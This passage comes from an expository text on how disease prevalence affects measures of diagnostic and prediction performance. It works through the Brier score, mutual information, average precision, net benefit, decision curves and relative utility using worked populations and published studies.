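| AUC of the yes/no result in that range | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| Mean risk stratification in that range | 1.7 points | 0.20 points |
| Mean risk stratification at a cutoff of 10% | 1.1 points | 0.05 points |

Katki used the same women for both populations, so the equal AUCs are not evidence that BRCAPRO discriminates equally well in them. The table shows that if it did, family history would change an average woman's risk about eight times as much among Ashkenazi Jews as in the general population.

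Women above the 10% cutoff had a risk 12.6 percentage points higher than women below it, compared with a difference of 3.4 points at the 0.78% cutoff. But only 4.5% of the Ashkenazi volunteers were above 10%, while 44% were above 0.78%. Mean risk stratification can also be written as 2 × d × p × (1 − p), where d is the difference in risk between the two groups and p is the proportion of people who test positive. A large difference in risk can therefore still produce little mean risk stratification when few people test positive.

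Katki considers a change of 1.7 percentage points meaningful because it is close to the prevalence of 2.3%. By the same standard, a change of 0.20 points in the general population would be just as meaningful, because the prevalence there is 0.26%. Dividing mean risk stratification by the prevalence, π, leaves 2(1 − π)J, which hardly depends on prevalence when a disease is rare. Judging the change relative to prevalence therefore removes the information about prevalence that the measure was supposed to add to AUC.

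Mean risk stratification also does not help much in choosing a cutoff within the most informative range. At a cutoff of 0.78%, a program would test 44% of Ashkenazi women and find 80% of carriers. At a cutoff of 5%, it would test about 8% of women, by Katki's formula, and find 45% of carriers. Mean risk stratification is about 1.7 points in both cases.

At cutoffs below 0.12%, BRCAPRO was more informative in the general population than among Ashkenazi Jews. Nearly all the Ashkenazi women were above such a low cutoff, so they learned almost nothing from the result.

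### The Brier score

The Brier score is the average squared difference between the predicted risk and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 for people with the disease and 0 for everyone else. Lower scores are better. *The Brier score does not evaluate the clinical utility of diagnostic tests* recounts that the score dates from 1950 and was designed for weather forecasts. Researchers disagree about using the score to choose models, and the paper's title states one side of that dispute.

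When predictions are well calibrated, the expected score is easy to calculate. A person with a risk of r has the disease with probability r, which gives a squared error of (1 − r)², and does not have it with probability 1 − r, which gives r². The average is

r(1 − r)² + (1 − r)r² = r(1 − r)

The expected Brier score is the mean of r(1 − r) over the population, a result that *Impact of predictor measurement heterogeneity across settings* also uses. It is 0.118 in A and 0.0097 in B. The score is about twelve times better in B, even though the test moves risks much less there. This is because almost everyone in B is healthy, so a prediction close to 0 is nearly always close to the outcome.

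Splitting the score into three parts separates the difficulty of the task from the quality of the predictions. *Computerized prediction of intensive care unit discharge after cardiac surgery* gives the formula:

Brier score = reliability − resolution + uncertainty

Uncertainty is π(1 − π), the score from predicting the prevalence for everyone. To calculate the other two parts, we group people by predicted risk. Reliability is the average squared difference between the predicted risk and the observed frequency of disease in each group. Despite its name, a lower value is better. Resolution is the average squared difference between the observed frequency in each group and the prevalence. The table also includes the doctors in B who use risks from A without correcting them.

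| | Population A | Population B, correct risks | Population B, uncorrected risks from A |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uncertainty | 0.1600 | 0.0099 | 0.0099 |
| Resolution | 0.0424 | 0.0002 | 0.0002 |
| Reliability | 0 | 0 | 0.0463 |
| Brier score | 0.1176 | 0.0097 | 0.0560 |

Predicting 1% for everyone in B would give a Brier score of 0.0099, which is much lower, and so better, than the 0.0560 for the uncorrected risks. Yet 0.0560 is less than half the score of the perfectly calibrated predictions in A. Someone who compared only these two scores would prefer the uncorrected predictions in B, which assign a 50% risk to people whose real risk is 3.9%.

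*On misconceptions about the Brier score in binary prediction models* (Hoessly, 2026) recommends comparing Brier scores only within the same population. Even when prevalence is equal, the best achievable score can differ between populations. Suppose half the people in each of three populations fall ill, and a model gives everyone their true risk, which is the best possible prediction. The expected score is 0.25 in a population where everyone's risk is 50%, about 0.17 where risks are spread evenly from 0 to 100%, and 0 where each person's risk is either 0 or 100%.

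### Does scaling remove the effect of prevalence?

The scaled Brier score is the proportional reduction in squared error compared with predicting the prevalence for everyone:

scaled Brier score = 1 − Brier score / [π(1 − π)]

For well-calibrated predictions, this is resolution divided by uncertainty, which is the share of the variation in outcomes that the predictions explain. It is 0.265 in A and 0.022 in B, so A now correctly ranks above B. For the uncorrected risks in B, it is −4.7.

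The scaled score depends on prevalence, although Wu and Lee write that it does not. In the running example, the sensitivity and specificity are the same in A and B, but the score is twelve times as high in A. Scaling fixes only the ends of the scale, so that a calibrated but useless test scores 0 and a perfect one scores 1 at any prevalence.

Gleiss explains the difference by expressing the scaled score for a yes/no test as the product of two proportions. The first, which Gleiss calls the degree of necessity, is the share of the average risk that a negative result removes. The second, the degree of sufficiency, is the share of the gap between the average risk and certainty that a positive result closes.

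| | Population A | Population B |
|---|---|---|
| Share of average risk removed by a negative result | 0.706 | 0.748 |
| Share of the distance to certainty covered by a positive result | 0.375 | 0.029 |
| Product (scaled Brier score) | 0.265 | 0.022 |

A negative result is about equally reassuring in both populations. The scores differ because a positive result raises a person's estimated risk from 20% to 50% in A but only from 1% to 3.9% in B.

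The standardized Gini and Pietra indices stay the same under label shift because they average unsquared differences in risk, and for a given ROC curve that average is proportional to π(1 − π). The Brier score uses squared differences, which shrink faster than π(1 − π) as a disease becomes rare.

Even a very good marker can therefore have a low scaled score when the disease is rare. Pepe and colleagues simulated a marker whose scores followed bell curves centered two standard deviations apart in men with and without high-grade cancer. This gives an AUC of 0.92, but at a prevalence of 4.7% the marker explained only 31% of the variation in outcomes. At a prevalence of 50% it would explain about 55%.

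Squaring also has the advantage of giving extra weight to people whose risks move a long way. In Gleiss's COVID-19 data, age and a set of blood measurements had almost the same total gain, 13.2 and 13.3 percentage points respectively, but the blood measurements explained 30% of the variation in deaths and age only 23%. When Gleiss reduced age to a yes/no variable, split at 71 years, the explained variation fell from 23% to 16%. Total gain barely changed, because it ignores differences in risk among people on the same side of the average.

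Chiu constructed more extreme examples, all with a prevalence of 20%. Two of the models had the same AUC, 0.70, and moved people's risks by the same average amount, 10.4 percentage points. One identified about 6.5% of people as certain to have the disease and had a scaled Brier score of 0.28. The other gave nobody a risk above 34% and scored 0.09. A doctor who acts only when a patient's risk is above 50% could use the first model but not the second.

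### Mutual information

Mutual information measures how much a test result reduces uncertainty about who has the disease, in bits. One bit is the uncertainty about a fair coin toss. For a person with a risk of r, the uncertainty, or entropy, is

H(r) = −r log₂ r − (1 − r) log₂(1 − r)

It is 1 bit at a risk of 50% and falls to 0 as the risk approaches 0 or 100%. Mutual information is the entropy before the test minus the average entropy after it. If NPV is the negative predictive value, then

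mutual information = H(π) − [p × H(PPV) + (1 − p) × H(1 − NPV)]

In A the entropy falls from 0.722 bits to an average of 0.539, so the mutual information is about 0.18 bits. In B the entropy falls from 0.081 bits to an average of 0.069, so the mutual information is about 0.012 bits. A positive result in A increases the entropy from 0.722 bits to 1, because it puts the risk at 50%, where uncertainty is greatest. The average still falls because the reduction among people who test negative outweighs this increase.

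Mutual information is closely related to the resolution part of the Brier score. *Stable reliability diagrams for probabilistic classifiers* lists both the Brier score and the logarithmic score, which is the negative logarithm of the probability predicted for the actual outcome. On average, both scores are best only when the predicted risk equals the true risk. With calibrated risks and logarithms to base 2, the average logarithmic score is the entropy that remains after the test. Mutual information is therefore the improvement in this score over predicting the prevalence for everyone, just as resolution is the improvement in the Brier score. Delong and Wüthrich (2026), in *Measures of predictive accuracy, miscalibration and discrimination*, treat both scores as members of one family and measure, for every score in it, how far the predictions are from their calibrated versions and how far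 they are from a constant.

Dividing each measure by its value for a perfect test shows how much of the effect of prevalence remains after scaling.

| | A | B | A, share of perfect test | B, share of perfect test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean risk stratification | 0.192 | 0.0119 | 60% | 60% |
| Resolution | 0.042 | 0.0002 | 26% | 2.2% |
| Mutual information (bits) | 0.18 | 0.012 | 25% | 15% |

The test provides similar shares of the possible resolution and information in A, but in B it provides 2.2% of the possible resolution and 15% of the possible information. A positive result in B raises a person's risk by only 2.9 percentage points, and resolution squares that change, which makes it tiny. Information uses logarithms, which depend on ratios, and the same result makes the person almost four times as likely to have the disease. A reader who sees only one of these scores could get quite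 a different impression of the test than a reader who sees only the other.

### Large changes in risk that change no decision

None of these formulas includes the benefit of treating a person with the disease or the harm of treating a person without it, so they can show how far a test moves people's risks but not whether anyone's risk crosses their treatment threshold.

In A, the test moves risks by an average of 19.2 percentage points but changes no decisions at a threshold of 5%. In B, it moves them by an average of 1.2 points but determines who gets treatment at a threshold of 2%. The predictiveness curve is more helpful than the single numbers because a doctor with a threshold can look up how many people fall on either side of it. But it does not show whether the benefit of treating people above the threshold outweighs the harm of treating some of them unnecessarily.

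Katki makes the same reservation about the BRCA results. BRCAPRO separates Ashkenazi women best at cutoffs from 0.78% to 5%, but a cutoff outside that range may still be the right one if the costs and benefits of genetic testing justify it. If two diseases have the same prevalence and their tests have the same sensitivity and specificity, every measure in this section has the same value for both, even if only one of the diseases is curable.

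## Precision–recall curves and average precision

Machine-learning researchers who study rare outcomes often use a precision–recall curve instead of an ROC curve. Recall is sensitivity, and precision is positive predictive value. For every cutoff, the curve shows what share of diseased people test positive and what share of positive results are correct. The curve depends on prevalence because precision does.

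### From a ROC point to precision

Each point on a ROC curve gives a sensitivity (TPR, for true-positive rate) and a false-positive rate (FPR). Together with the prevalence, these two rates give precision by the formula from earlier:

precision = π × TPR / [π × TPR + (1 − π) × FPR]

Dividing the top and bottom by π × TPR gives

precision = 1 / [1 + (1 − π)/π × FPR/TPR]

For the yes/no test, FPR/TPR is 0.20 / 0.80 = 0.25. The odds against disease, (1 − π)/π, are 4 in population A and 99 in population B. At a recall of 80%, precision is therefore 1 / (1 + 1) = 50% in A and 1 / (1 + 24.75) = 3.9% in B.

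One ROC curve thus produces a different precision–recall curve for each prevalence. To raise recall above 80%, doctors would have to count some people who test negative as positive. At a recall of 90%, precision is 27% in A and 1.5% in B. At a recall of 100%, everyone counts as positive and precision equals the prevalence, π, so every precision–recall curve ends at that height, as Sameni notes. A useless test has a precision of π at every level of recall, so the chance level is a horizontal line at 20% in A and 1% in B.

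Software that joins points on a precision–recall curve with straight lines overstates precision, because the true curve runs below those lines. In A, precision is 50% at 80% recall and 20% at 100% recall. A straight line would put precision at 35% at 90% recall, but the true precision is 27%.

Williams (2020), in *The Effect of Class Imbalance on Precision-Recall Curves*, checked the formula on simulated data. He drew the curve for a test set with 5,000 positive and 5,000 negative cases, then used the formula to predict the curve for a set with 500 positive cases. The prediction closely matched the actual curve. *On Model Evaluation under Non-constant Class Imbalance* (2020) recommends using this calculation routinely. Researchers can estimate sensitivity and the false-positive rate from a test set with enough positive and negative cases, then calculate a curve for each prevalence of interest.

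### Average precision

Average precision is the area under the precision–recall curve. Software usually lowers the cutoff one score at a time, multiplies each increase in recall by the precision at that cutoff, and adds up the results. For the yes/no test, this takes two steps. In population A, the first step raises recall from 0 to 80% at a precision of 50%, and the second raises it to 100% at a precision of 20%, so average precision is 0.80 × 0.50 + 0.20 × 0.20 = 0.44. In population B, the same calculation gives 0.033. A perfect test scores 1 in both populations.

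The exponential score from earlier sections has the same AUC as the yes/no test, 0.80, but a very different average precision.

| | Population A (π = 20%) | Population B (π = 1%) |
|---|---|---|
| Average precision of a useless test | 0.20 | 0.01 |
| Average precision of the yes/no test | 0.44 | 0.033 |
| Average precision of the exponential score | 0.65 | 0.26 |
| Precision at 80% recall, yes/no test | 50% | 3.9% |
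| Precision at 80% recall, exponential score | 33% | 1.9% |

In B, the exponential score has almost eight times the average precision of the yes/no test, although its precision at 80% recall is only half that of the test. The score's highest values are strong evidence of disease, so its precision is very high at low recall, which raises its average precision.

In one simulation, Baygin and colleagues drew 100 scores for positive cases and 100 for negative cases from bell curves 1.5 standard deviations apart. To lower the prevalence from 50% to 1%, they kept the positive scores and used 99 copies of each negative score. AUC was 0.866 in both data sets, but average precision fell from 0.884 to 0.354. The expected average precision of a random ranking is 0.512 at 50% prevalence and 0.011 at 1%, slightly more than the prevalence because the samples are finite.

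Average precision would fall more steeply in a real population with these distributions. Applying the precision formula to the bell curves themselves gives an average precision of about 0.12 at 1% prevalence. Copying the 100 negative scores never produces one higher than the original maximum, whereas 9,900 new draws from the bell curve would include about 13 more than three standard deviations above the negative average. Those few high scores greatly reduce precision at the top of the ranking.

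### Screening tests with similar AUCs

Yuan, Su and Zhu (2015), in *Threshold-Free Measures for Assessing the Performance of Medical Screening Tests*, compared the two measures on proteins that might reveal prostate cancer. The data came from 83 men with late-stage cancer and 82 healthy men. To imitate screening, they copied the healthy men's data 10 or 100 times.

| Protein marker | AUC in the original data | Average precision, π ≈ 50% | Average precision, π ≈ 9% | Average precision, π ≈ 1% |
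|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8355.562 | 0.849 | 0.856 | 0.606 | 0.571 |
| 7819.751 | 0.850 | 0.802 | 0.370 | 0.062 |
| 9149.121 | 0.832 | 0.822 | 0.512 | 0.225 |
| 5074.164 | 0.886 | 0.833 | 0.306 | 0.043 |

The first two markers have almost the same AUC, but at 1% prevalence the first has about nine times the average precision of the second. The last marker has the highest AUC but, at low prevalence, the lowest average precision. A researcher who used AUC from the case-control data to choose a marker could therefore pick the wrong one for a screening program that follows up only the people with the highest scores.

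The figures for 1% prevalence are much less certain than they look, because they depend on only 82 healthy men. The first marker probably keeps its high average precision because more than half of the patients scored above all of those men. But a cutoff that produces no false positives among 82 men could still have a false-positive rate of 3% in the population. If that cutoff detected 57% of cancers, its precision at 1% prevalence would be about 16% rather than 100%.

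Yuan and colleagues also used a trial in which more than 42,000 women had both digital and film mammograms. About 0.8% of the women had breast cancer. Digital mammography had the higher AUC (0.753 against 0.735), while film had the higher average precision (0.166 against 0.144). Film did better among the images rated most suspicious. Of the 46 women with one of the two highest ratings on film, 37 had cancer, compared with 28 of 40 on digital. The standard errors of the average precisions were about 0.02, so the difference in average precision could easily be due to chance.

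The two measures can also disagree about models that estimate a patient's risk. *Is the new model better?* (Zhou, Lu and colleagues, 2020) compares two models that predict ovarian failure in survivors of childhood cancer. One uses the radiation dose prescribed to the abdomen and pelvis, and the other uses the estimated dose that reached the ovaries. Of 875 survivors, 50 had ovarian failure.

| | Prescribed dose | Ovarian dose |
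|---|---|---|
| AUC | 0.96 | 0.94 |
| Average precision | 0.46 | 0.68 |
| Survivors with a predicted risk of 50% or more | 13 | 37 |
| Of these, survivors with ovarian failure | 6 | 30 |

The ovarian-dose model is clearly better for finding a high-risk group to counsel about preserving fertility, even though its AUC is slightly lower.

### The case for precision–recall curves

Saito and Rehmsmeier (2015), in *The Precision-Recall Plot Is More Informative than the ROC Plot*, argue that ROC curves mislead readers when the outcome is rare. They simulated tests on 1,000 positive cases and either 1,000 or 10,000 negative ones. One test found 500 of the positive cases at a false-positive rate of 16%. Its point on the ROC curve was the same in both datasets, but it produced 160 false positives in the balanced data and 1,600 in the unbalanced data, so precision fell from about 75% to about 25%.

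They also compared two tests with the same AUC, 0.80. The "good early retrieval" test has the same ROC curve as the exponential score. The "poor early retrieval" test has more of its positive cases among the lower scores. Average precision was higher for the first test in both data sets.

Saito and Rehmsmeier then re-evaluated software that searches genomes for microRNAs, short molecules that help regulate genes. In one worm data set, only 0.8% of the candidates were known microRNA genes. The program RNAmicro had the highest AUC, 0.886, but its average precision was 0.054, about half the 0.106 of MiRFinder, which had an AUC of 0.772.

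These findings show that a reader who sees only a ROC curve can badly misjudge how many positive results will be correct. It does not follow that researchers should always choose the model with the highest average precision.

Richardson, Trevizani and colleagues (2024) reply in *The receiver operating characteristic curve accurately assesses imbalanced datasets* that anyone who knows the prevalence can calculate precision from the ROC curve. Researchers who care mainly about the highest scores can use the partial AUC, which covers only part of the curve, such as false-positive rates up to 10%. In their simulations, the partial AUC distinguished Saito and Rehmsmeier's two early-retrieval tests and stayed the same when prevalence changed. However, researchers have to choose the limit, and 10% would be far too lenient for a disease as rare as the one in B if doctors needed half of the positive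 results to be correct.

Richardson and colleagues also explain why some studies report AUCs that rise as an outcome becomes rarer. If researchers make the outcome rarer by adding negative cases that are very easy to recognize, the task becomes easier and AUC rises. Average precision stays the same if all the added cases score below every positive case. Adding these cases changes the case mix, so label shift does not hold.

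### What average precision gives weight to

McDermott, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *A Closer Look at AUROC and AUPRC under Class Imbalance*, dispute the claim that average precision is generally better than AUC for rare outcomes. Their first theorem puts the two measures in the same form:

AUC = 1 − average of FPR

average precision = 1 − (1 − π) × average of (FPR / p)

Both averages use the score of each diseased person in turn as the cutoff, and p is the share of the population that tests positive at that cutoff. The second line holds because (1 − π) × FPR / p is the share of positive results that are false. At high cutoffs p is small, so dividing by p gives false positives at those cutoffs much more weight.

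The 10,000 people in B form 990,000 pairs of a diseased and a non-diseased person. If a ranking places a non-diseased person just above a diseased one, swapping the two corrects one of these pairs, so AUC rises by about one millionth wherever they were in the ranking. Average precision rises by 0.005 if the swap moves a diseased person from second place to first, but by less than 1/26,000 of that if it moves the 80th diseased person from place 2,060 to place 2,059.

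McDermott and colleagues' second theorem is that correcting a mistake among higher scores always raises average precision more. This is true if precision falls steadily down the ranking, but not in general. Suppose a ranking starts with ten non-diseased people, followed by a diseased person, a non-diseased person and another diseased person. Correcting the upper mistake by moving the first diseased person up one place raises average precision from 0.122 to 0.127, while correcting the lower one by moving the second diseased person up one place raises it to 0.129. The theorem fails for some models whose highest scores are mostly wrong, though it describes most useful models well.

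Their third theorem concerns two groups with different prevalences. If the model is well calibrated in the lower-prevalence group, and the disease is rare enough there, the correction that raises average precision most will almost certainly be within the higher-prevalence group. People in the lower-prevalence group seldom have scores high enough for a correction among them to raise average precision much.

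McDermott and colleagues simulated this with two groups, whose prevalences were 5% and 1%. When they repeatedly made whichever correction raised overall AUC most, ranking improved about equally in both groups. When they used average precision instead, ranking improved mainly in the 5% group. When they used average precision to choose among random reshufflings of the scores, AUC fell in the 1% group. Each group had only 100 or 200 people, so the 1% group would have had only one or two cases.

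They also trained models on four real data sets, comparing groups by sex and by race. Results were mixed where the groups had similar prevalences, but average precision favored the higher-prevalence group more as the difference in prevalence grew, with a correlation of 0.905 across the eight comparisons.

### Which measure suits a rare disease?

McDermott and colleagues recommend AUC when nobody knows yet how a model will be used, when missed cases are especially harmful, or when several groups should benefit equally. They recommend average precision when false positives are costly and fairness between groups is not a concern, as in choosing a few molecules for expensive laboratory tests. They think the choice should depend on these considerations rather than on how rare the outcome is.

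McDermott and colleagues prefer AUC for early cancer screening because a missed cancer does so much harm, but Yuan and colleagues prefer average precision because screening for a rare disease must produce few false positives.

The best cutoff on a ROC curve depends on both prevalence and the treatment threshold, so neither recommendation suits every screening program. At a threshold of 10%, the best cutoff for the exponential score has a sensitivity of 83% in A but only 28% in B. If the threshold is fixed, the top of the ranking matters more when the disease is rarer. But if the threshold is lower where the disease is rarer, perhaps because a positive result leads only to a cheap second test, the best cutoff may hardly move. Rarity is therefore relevant to the choice between the measures, but McDermott and colleagues are right that it is not enough to settle it.

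Many papers claim that average precision is better than AUC for unbalanced data. McDermott and colleagues searched more than 1.5 million papers and found 424 that made this claim. Of these, 167 cited no source, and another 135 cited only papers that do not make the claim. Adding more negative cases of the same kind does not change AUC, so abundant normal samples cannot dominate it, but *VAE-Inf* (2026), which presents a method for classifying unbalanced data, still warns that they may.

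### Comparing average precision across populations

An average precision of 0.26 would be excellent in B, where a useless test scores 0.01, but poor in A, where a useless test scores 0.20. Readers therefore need to know the prevalence to interpret average precision. The obvious ways of adjusting for prevalence give different results, as the yes/no test shows.

| | Population A | Population B |
|---|---|---|
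| Average precision (AP) | 0.44 | 0.033 |
| AP − π | 0.24 | 0.023 |
| AP / π | 2.2 | 3.3 |
| (AP − π) / (1 − π) | 0.30 | 0.023 |

The test looks better in A after subtraction but better in B after division. Richardson and colleagues tried all three adjustments in simulations, and none removed the effect of prevalence.

The last adjustment does give a useless test a score of 0 and a perfect test a score of 1 in any population. Su, Yuan and Zhu (2013), in *Threshold-free Evaluation of Medical Tests for Classification and Prediction*, show why prevalence still affects the scores in between. For a simple model of a test, they derive

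(AP − π) / (1 − π) ≈ initial precision × (2 × AUC − 1)

where initial precision is the precision among the people with the highest scores. For the yes/no test the formula is exact, giving 0.50 × 0.60 = 0.30 in A and 0.039 × 0.60 = 0.023 in B. The second factor is the Gini index, which does not depend on prevalence, but the first does.

Flach and Kull proposed rescaling precision at each point before drawing the curve. Williams shows that their "precision gain" equals 1 − FPR/TPR, so at 80% recall the yes/no test has a precision gain of 0.75 in both populations. Flach and Kull also rescale recall, but the rescaled recall still depends on prevalence.

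Another solution is to calculate average precision for every population at the same reference prevalence. At 20%, the yes/no test scores 0.44 whether the data come from A or B. This makes the comparison fair, but the score no longer describes the results doctors in B would see. *Robust performance metrics for imbalanced classification problems* (2024) suggests plotting the curve for the prevalence expected in the target population, and possibly for several others. With Zhou and colleagues' formula, researchers can do the same for average precision using data from a case-control study, as long as they supply the prevalence.

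### Why average precision contains no costs

Average precision depends on prevalence but does not account for the benefit of treating a diseased person or the harm of treating a healthy one. It gives equal weight to precision at every level of recall, including levels at which no doctor would use the test. It also uses only the ranking of people by risk, so doctors in B who used uncorrected risks from A would get the same average precision, 0.033, as doctors who used corrected ones.

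Other measures based on precision have the same limitation. In another simulation, Baygin and colleagues assumed that a missed case costs 20 times as much as a false positive. Of the five cutoffs they compared, the one with the highest F1 score also had the highest total cost, because it missed 22% of the cases.

A test with much higher average precision can still be the worse choice. In B, the exponential score has an average precision of 0.26 and the yes/no test only 0.033. At a treatment threshold of 10%, the exponential score is better, since the yes/no test is useless there. At a threshold of 2%, one detected case offsets 49 false positives, so the yes/no test's 80 true positives and 1,980 false positives have a net value of about 40 detected cases. The exponential score at its best cutoff detects about 50 cases and produces about 610 false positives, for a slightly lower net value of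 about 37.

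## Net benefit, relative utility and related decision measures

At a threshold of 2%, the yes/no test has a net benefit of about 40 detected cases in population B, and the exponential score has about 37. Net benefit at this threshold is the number of true positives minus 1/49 of the number of false positives. Medical researchers have used the measure since 2006, but the calculation dates from 1884, when American scientists were arguing about tornado forecasts.

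### Peirce's two measures

In the spring of 1884, Sergeant John Finley of the US Army Signal Service forecast whether tornadoes would occur in each of 18 districts. *Finley Tornados*, a web page from the Australian weather research group CAWCR, gives the combined results.

| | Tornado | No tornado |
|---|---|---|
| Finley forecast a tornado | 28 | 72 |
| Finley forecast no tornado | 23 | 2,680 |

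Finley's tornado forecasts were right 96.6% of the time, but never predicting a tornado would have been right 98.2% of the time. *Looking Into the i of the Storm* (Beh, 2024) recounts that this objection appeared in a letter to *Science* within a month. Meehl and Rosen made the same objection about psychological tests 70 years later.

The philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce replied to Finley in a two-page note, *The numerical measure of the success of predictions*, which proposed two measures. He called the first the "science of the method". Suppose an infallible witness answers a share i of the questions, and an ignorant witness answers the rest, saying "tornado" at random a share j of the time. Together they would have

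hit rate = i + (1 − i) × j

false-alarm rate = (1 − i) × j

Subtracting the second line from the first leaves i, so i is the hit rate minus the false-alarm rate. This is Youden's index, published in 1950. Baker and Kramer (2007) discuss the connection in *Peirce, Youden, and Receiver Operating Characteristic Curves*. For Finley's forecasts, i is 28/51 − 72/2,752, or 0.52. The forecasts were as good as if the infallible witness had answered 52% of the questions and the ignorant witness had answered the rest, saying "tornado" about 5% of the time.

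Peirce's second measure was the "utility of the method", or average profit per forecast:

(profit × true positives − loss × false positives) / number of forecasts

The profit is the benefit of a correct tornado warning, and the loss is the harm of a false alarm. Finley gave 28 correct warnings and 72 false ones, so his forecasts were better than no warnings if the profit was more than 2.6 times the loss.

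Only the second measure depends on how common tornadoes are. If they had been a tenth as common and Finley's hit and false-alarm rates had stayed the same, i would still have been 0.52. But he would have given about 3 correct warnings and 73 false ones, and the profit from a correct warning would have had to be 26 times the loss from a false one for the warnings to break even.

### From profit to net benefit

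The profit and the loss are hard to measure in medicine. If we divide Peirce's formula by the profit, only the ratio of loss to profit remains, and at the treatment threshold this ratio equals t/(1 − t). Vickers and Elkin (2006) used this to define net benefit in *Decision curve analysis*:

net benefit = true positives per person − false positives per person × t/(1 − t)

We can also write it in terms of prevalence and a point on the ROC curve:

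net benefit = π × TPR − (1 − π) × FPR × t/(1 − t)

*Net benefit approaches to the evaluation of prediction models* (Vickers, Van Calster and Steyerberg, 2016) describes the weight on false positives as an exchange rate between harms and benefits. Net benefit is measured in detected cases per person, so the test's net benefit of 0.0040 in B at a threshold of 2% is equivalent to detecting 40 cases among 10,000 people with no false positives.

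A test is useful only if it does better than both treating everyone and treating no one. Treating no one has a net benefit of 0. Treating everyone has a sensitivity and a false-positive rate of 1, so its net benefit is π − (1 − π) × t/(1 − t), which simplifies to (π − t)/(1 − t). This is positive when the threshold t is below the prevalence π and negative when it is above.

| Population and threshold | Treat people who test positive | Treat everyone | Gain over the better default |
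|---|---|---|---|
| A, 2% | 0.157 | 0.184 | None |
| A, 5% | 0.152 | 0.158 | None |
| A, 10% | 0.142 | 0.111 | 0.031 |
| B, 2% | 0.0040 | −0.0102 | 0.0040 |
| B, 5% | −0.0024 | −0.042 | None |
| B, 10% | −0.014 | −0.10 | None |

We found earlier, by comparing each patient's risk with the threshold, that the test is useful in A at a threshold of 10% and in B at 2%. Net benefit also measures the size of the gain, which is equivalent to about 311 detected cases per 10,000 people in A and 40 in B.

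In A, the test improves on treating everyone even though it misses 400 of the 2,000 cases, because it spares 6,400 people an unnecessary treatment. At a threshold of 10%, one missed case counts as much as nine unnecessary treatments, so the 400 missed cases offset 3,600 of the 6,400. The remaining gain is equivalent to 2,800 fewer unnecessary treatments or, dividing by nine, 311 more detected cases.

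In *Decision curve analysis revisited*, Rousson and Zumbrunn (2011) call the version of net benefit that counts avoided treatments the "net benefit for the untreated". It always ranks models in the same order as ordinary net benefit, but its scale is different, so a difference between models that is invisible on one graph can be obvious on the other. They suggest adding the two versions together.

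### How to read a decision curve

A decision curve plots net benefit against the threshold. The graph also has a horizontal line at 0 for treating no one and a falling curve for treating everyone. The curve for treating everyone starts at the prevalence and crosses 0 where the threshold equals the prevalence. A reader finds the threshold that suits the treatment and looks for the highest curve there.

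If doctors in A treat everyone whose risk is at least t, the curve for the yes/no test follows the treat-everyone curve up to a threshold of 5.9%, lies above both defaults between 5.9% and 50%, and is 0 at higher thresholds. In B, the test is better than both defaults only between 0.25% and 3.9%. Some researchers instead draw the curve as if doctors always treated the people who test positive. Outside these ranges, that curve falls below the better default, as in the table above.

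Rousson and Zumbrunn drew decision curves for 4,658 people from the Framingham Heart Study, 30% of whom died of coronary heart disease within 30 years. A model that used only cholesterol was better than both treating everyone and treating no one at thresholds from about 15% to 35%. Adding sex, age, body mass index and blood pressure extended the range to about 50%.

They then fixed the larger model's cutoff at 30.6%, where Youden's index was highest, and calculated the net benefit for people with other treatment thresholds. The net benefit soon fell below that of the better default as the threshold moved away from 30.6%. The cutoff suited people whose threshold was close to the prevalence, but many others would have done better to ignore the model.

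Testing a model on the data used to build it makes the model look more useful than it is, so researchers who draw a decision curve need to correct for this. In simulations reported in *Extensions to decision curve analysis* (Vickers, Cronin and colleagues, 2008), repeated tenfold cross-validation gave the best correction.

### Event rates above and below the threshold

The height of a decision curve can be hard to interpret. Hoessly (2026), in *Why Decision Curves Go Above or Below Treat-All and Treat-None*, explains it using the more familiar event rates among people classified as positive (the positive predictive value) and among people classified as negative.

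Let p be the share of people who test positive. The true positives are then p × PPV and the false positives p × (1 − PPV). Putting these into the definition of net benefit gives

net benefit = p × (PPV − t) / (1 − t)

so a model is better than treating no one exactly when the event rate among the positives is above the threshold. A similar calculation for the people who test negative gives

net benefit − net benefit of treating everyone = (1 − p) × (t − event rate among negatives) / (1 − t)

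so a model is better than treating everyone exactly when the event rate among the negatives is below the threshold.

For the yes/no test, these two conditions amount to the earlier rule that the threshold must lie between the risk after a negative result and the risk after a positive one. A tornado occurred in 28% of the cases where Finley predicted one and in 0.85% of the others, so by the same rule his forecasts were useful to anyone with a threshold between 0.85% and 28%.

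These conditions also explain why poor calibration can make a model harmful. A model that overestimates risk puts low-risk people above the threshold. The event rate among the positives can then fall below t, which makes the model worse than treating no one. This happens when the doctors in B use uncorrected risks from A with a threshold of 10%. Their net benefit is −0.014, a loss equivalent to missing 140 cases per 10,000 people. A model that underestimates risk can leave too many future cases among the negatives and do worse than treating everyone.

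If the event rate matches the prediction at every level of predicted risk, a model is never expected to do worse than either default. Hoessly points out that a model with the wrong risks can still be useful if its errors do not put too many people on the wrong side of the threshold. In a small sample, even a good model can do worse than a default by chance, so he recommends plotting the uncertainty around a decision curve. He also warns that net benefit is arbitrary if the threshold does not reflect the real benefits and harms of the treatment.

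### Relative utility

The gain of 0.0040 in B is small partly because only 1% of people have the disease, so even a perfect test, one that reveals who has it, would gain only 0.01. Relative utility is the gain as a share of a perfect test's gain. Baker, Cook and colleagues (2009) introduced it in *Using relative utility curves to evaluate risk prediction*.

When the threshold is above the prevalence, the better default is to treat no one. A perfect test then gains π, because it detects every case without any false positives. Dividing the test's net benefit by π gives

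relative utility = TPR − FPR × [(1 − π)/π] × [t/(1 − t)]

The two brackets multiply to the odds of the threshold divided by the odds of the prevalence. If we call this ratio k, then

relative utility = TPR − k × FPR (for t above π)

When the threshold is below the prevalence, the better default is to treat everyone. A perfect test then gains (1 − π) × t/(1 − t) by sparing every person without the disease an unnecessary treatment. Dividing the test's gain over treating everyone by this amount gives the mirror formula:

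relative utility = (1 − FPR) − (1 − TPR)/k (for t below π)

In A, at a 10% threshold, k is (1/9)/(1/4) = 0.44, and relative utility is 0.80 − 0.20/0.44 = 0.35. In B, at a 2% threshold, k is (1/49)/(1/99) = 2.02, and relative utility is 0.80 − 2.02 × 0.20 = 0.40. *Criteria for evaluating risk prediction of multiple outcomes* gives equivalent formulas and notes that they assume the test itself costs almost nothing.

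Prevalence and threshold appear in these formulas only through k, so two populations with the same ROC curve and the same k have the same relative utility, even if their prevalences differ.

| k | Threshold in A | Threshold in B | Relative utility in both | Gain in A | Gain in B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 5.9% | 0.25% | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.44 | 10% | 0.45% | 0.35 | 0.031 | 0.0016 |
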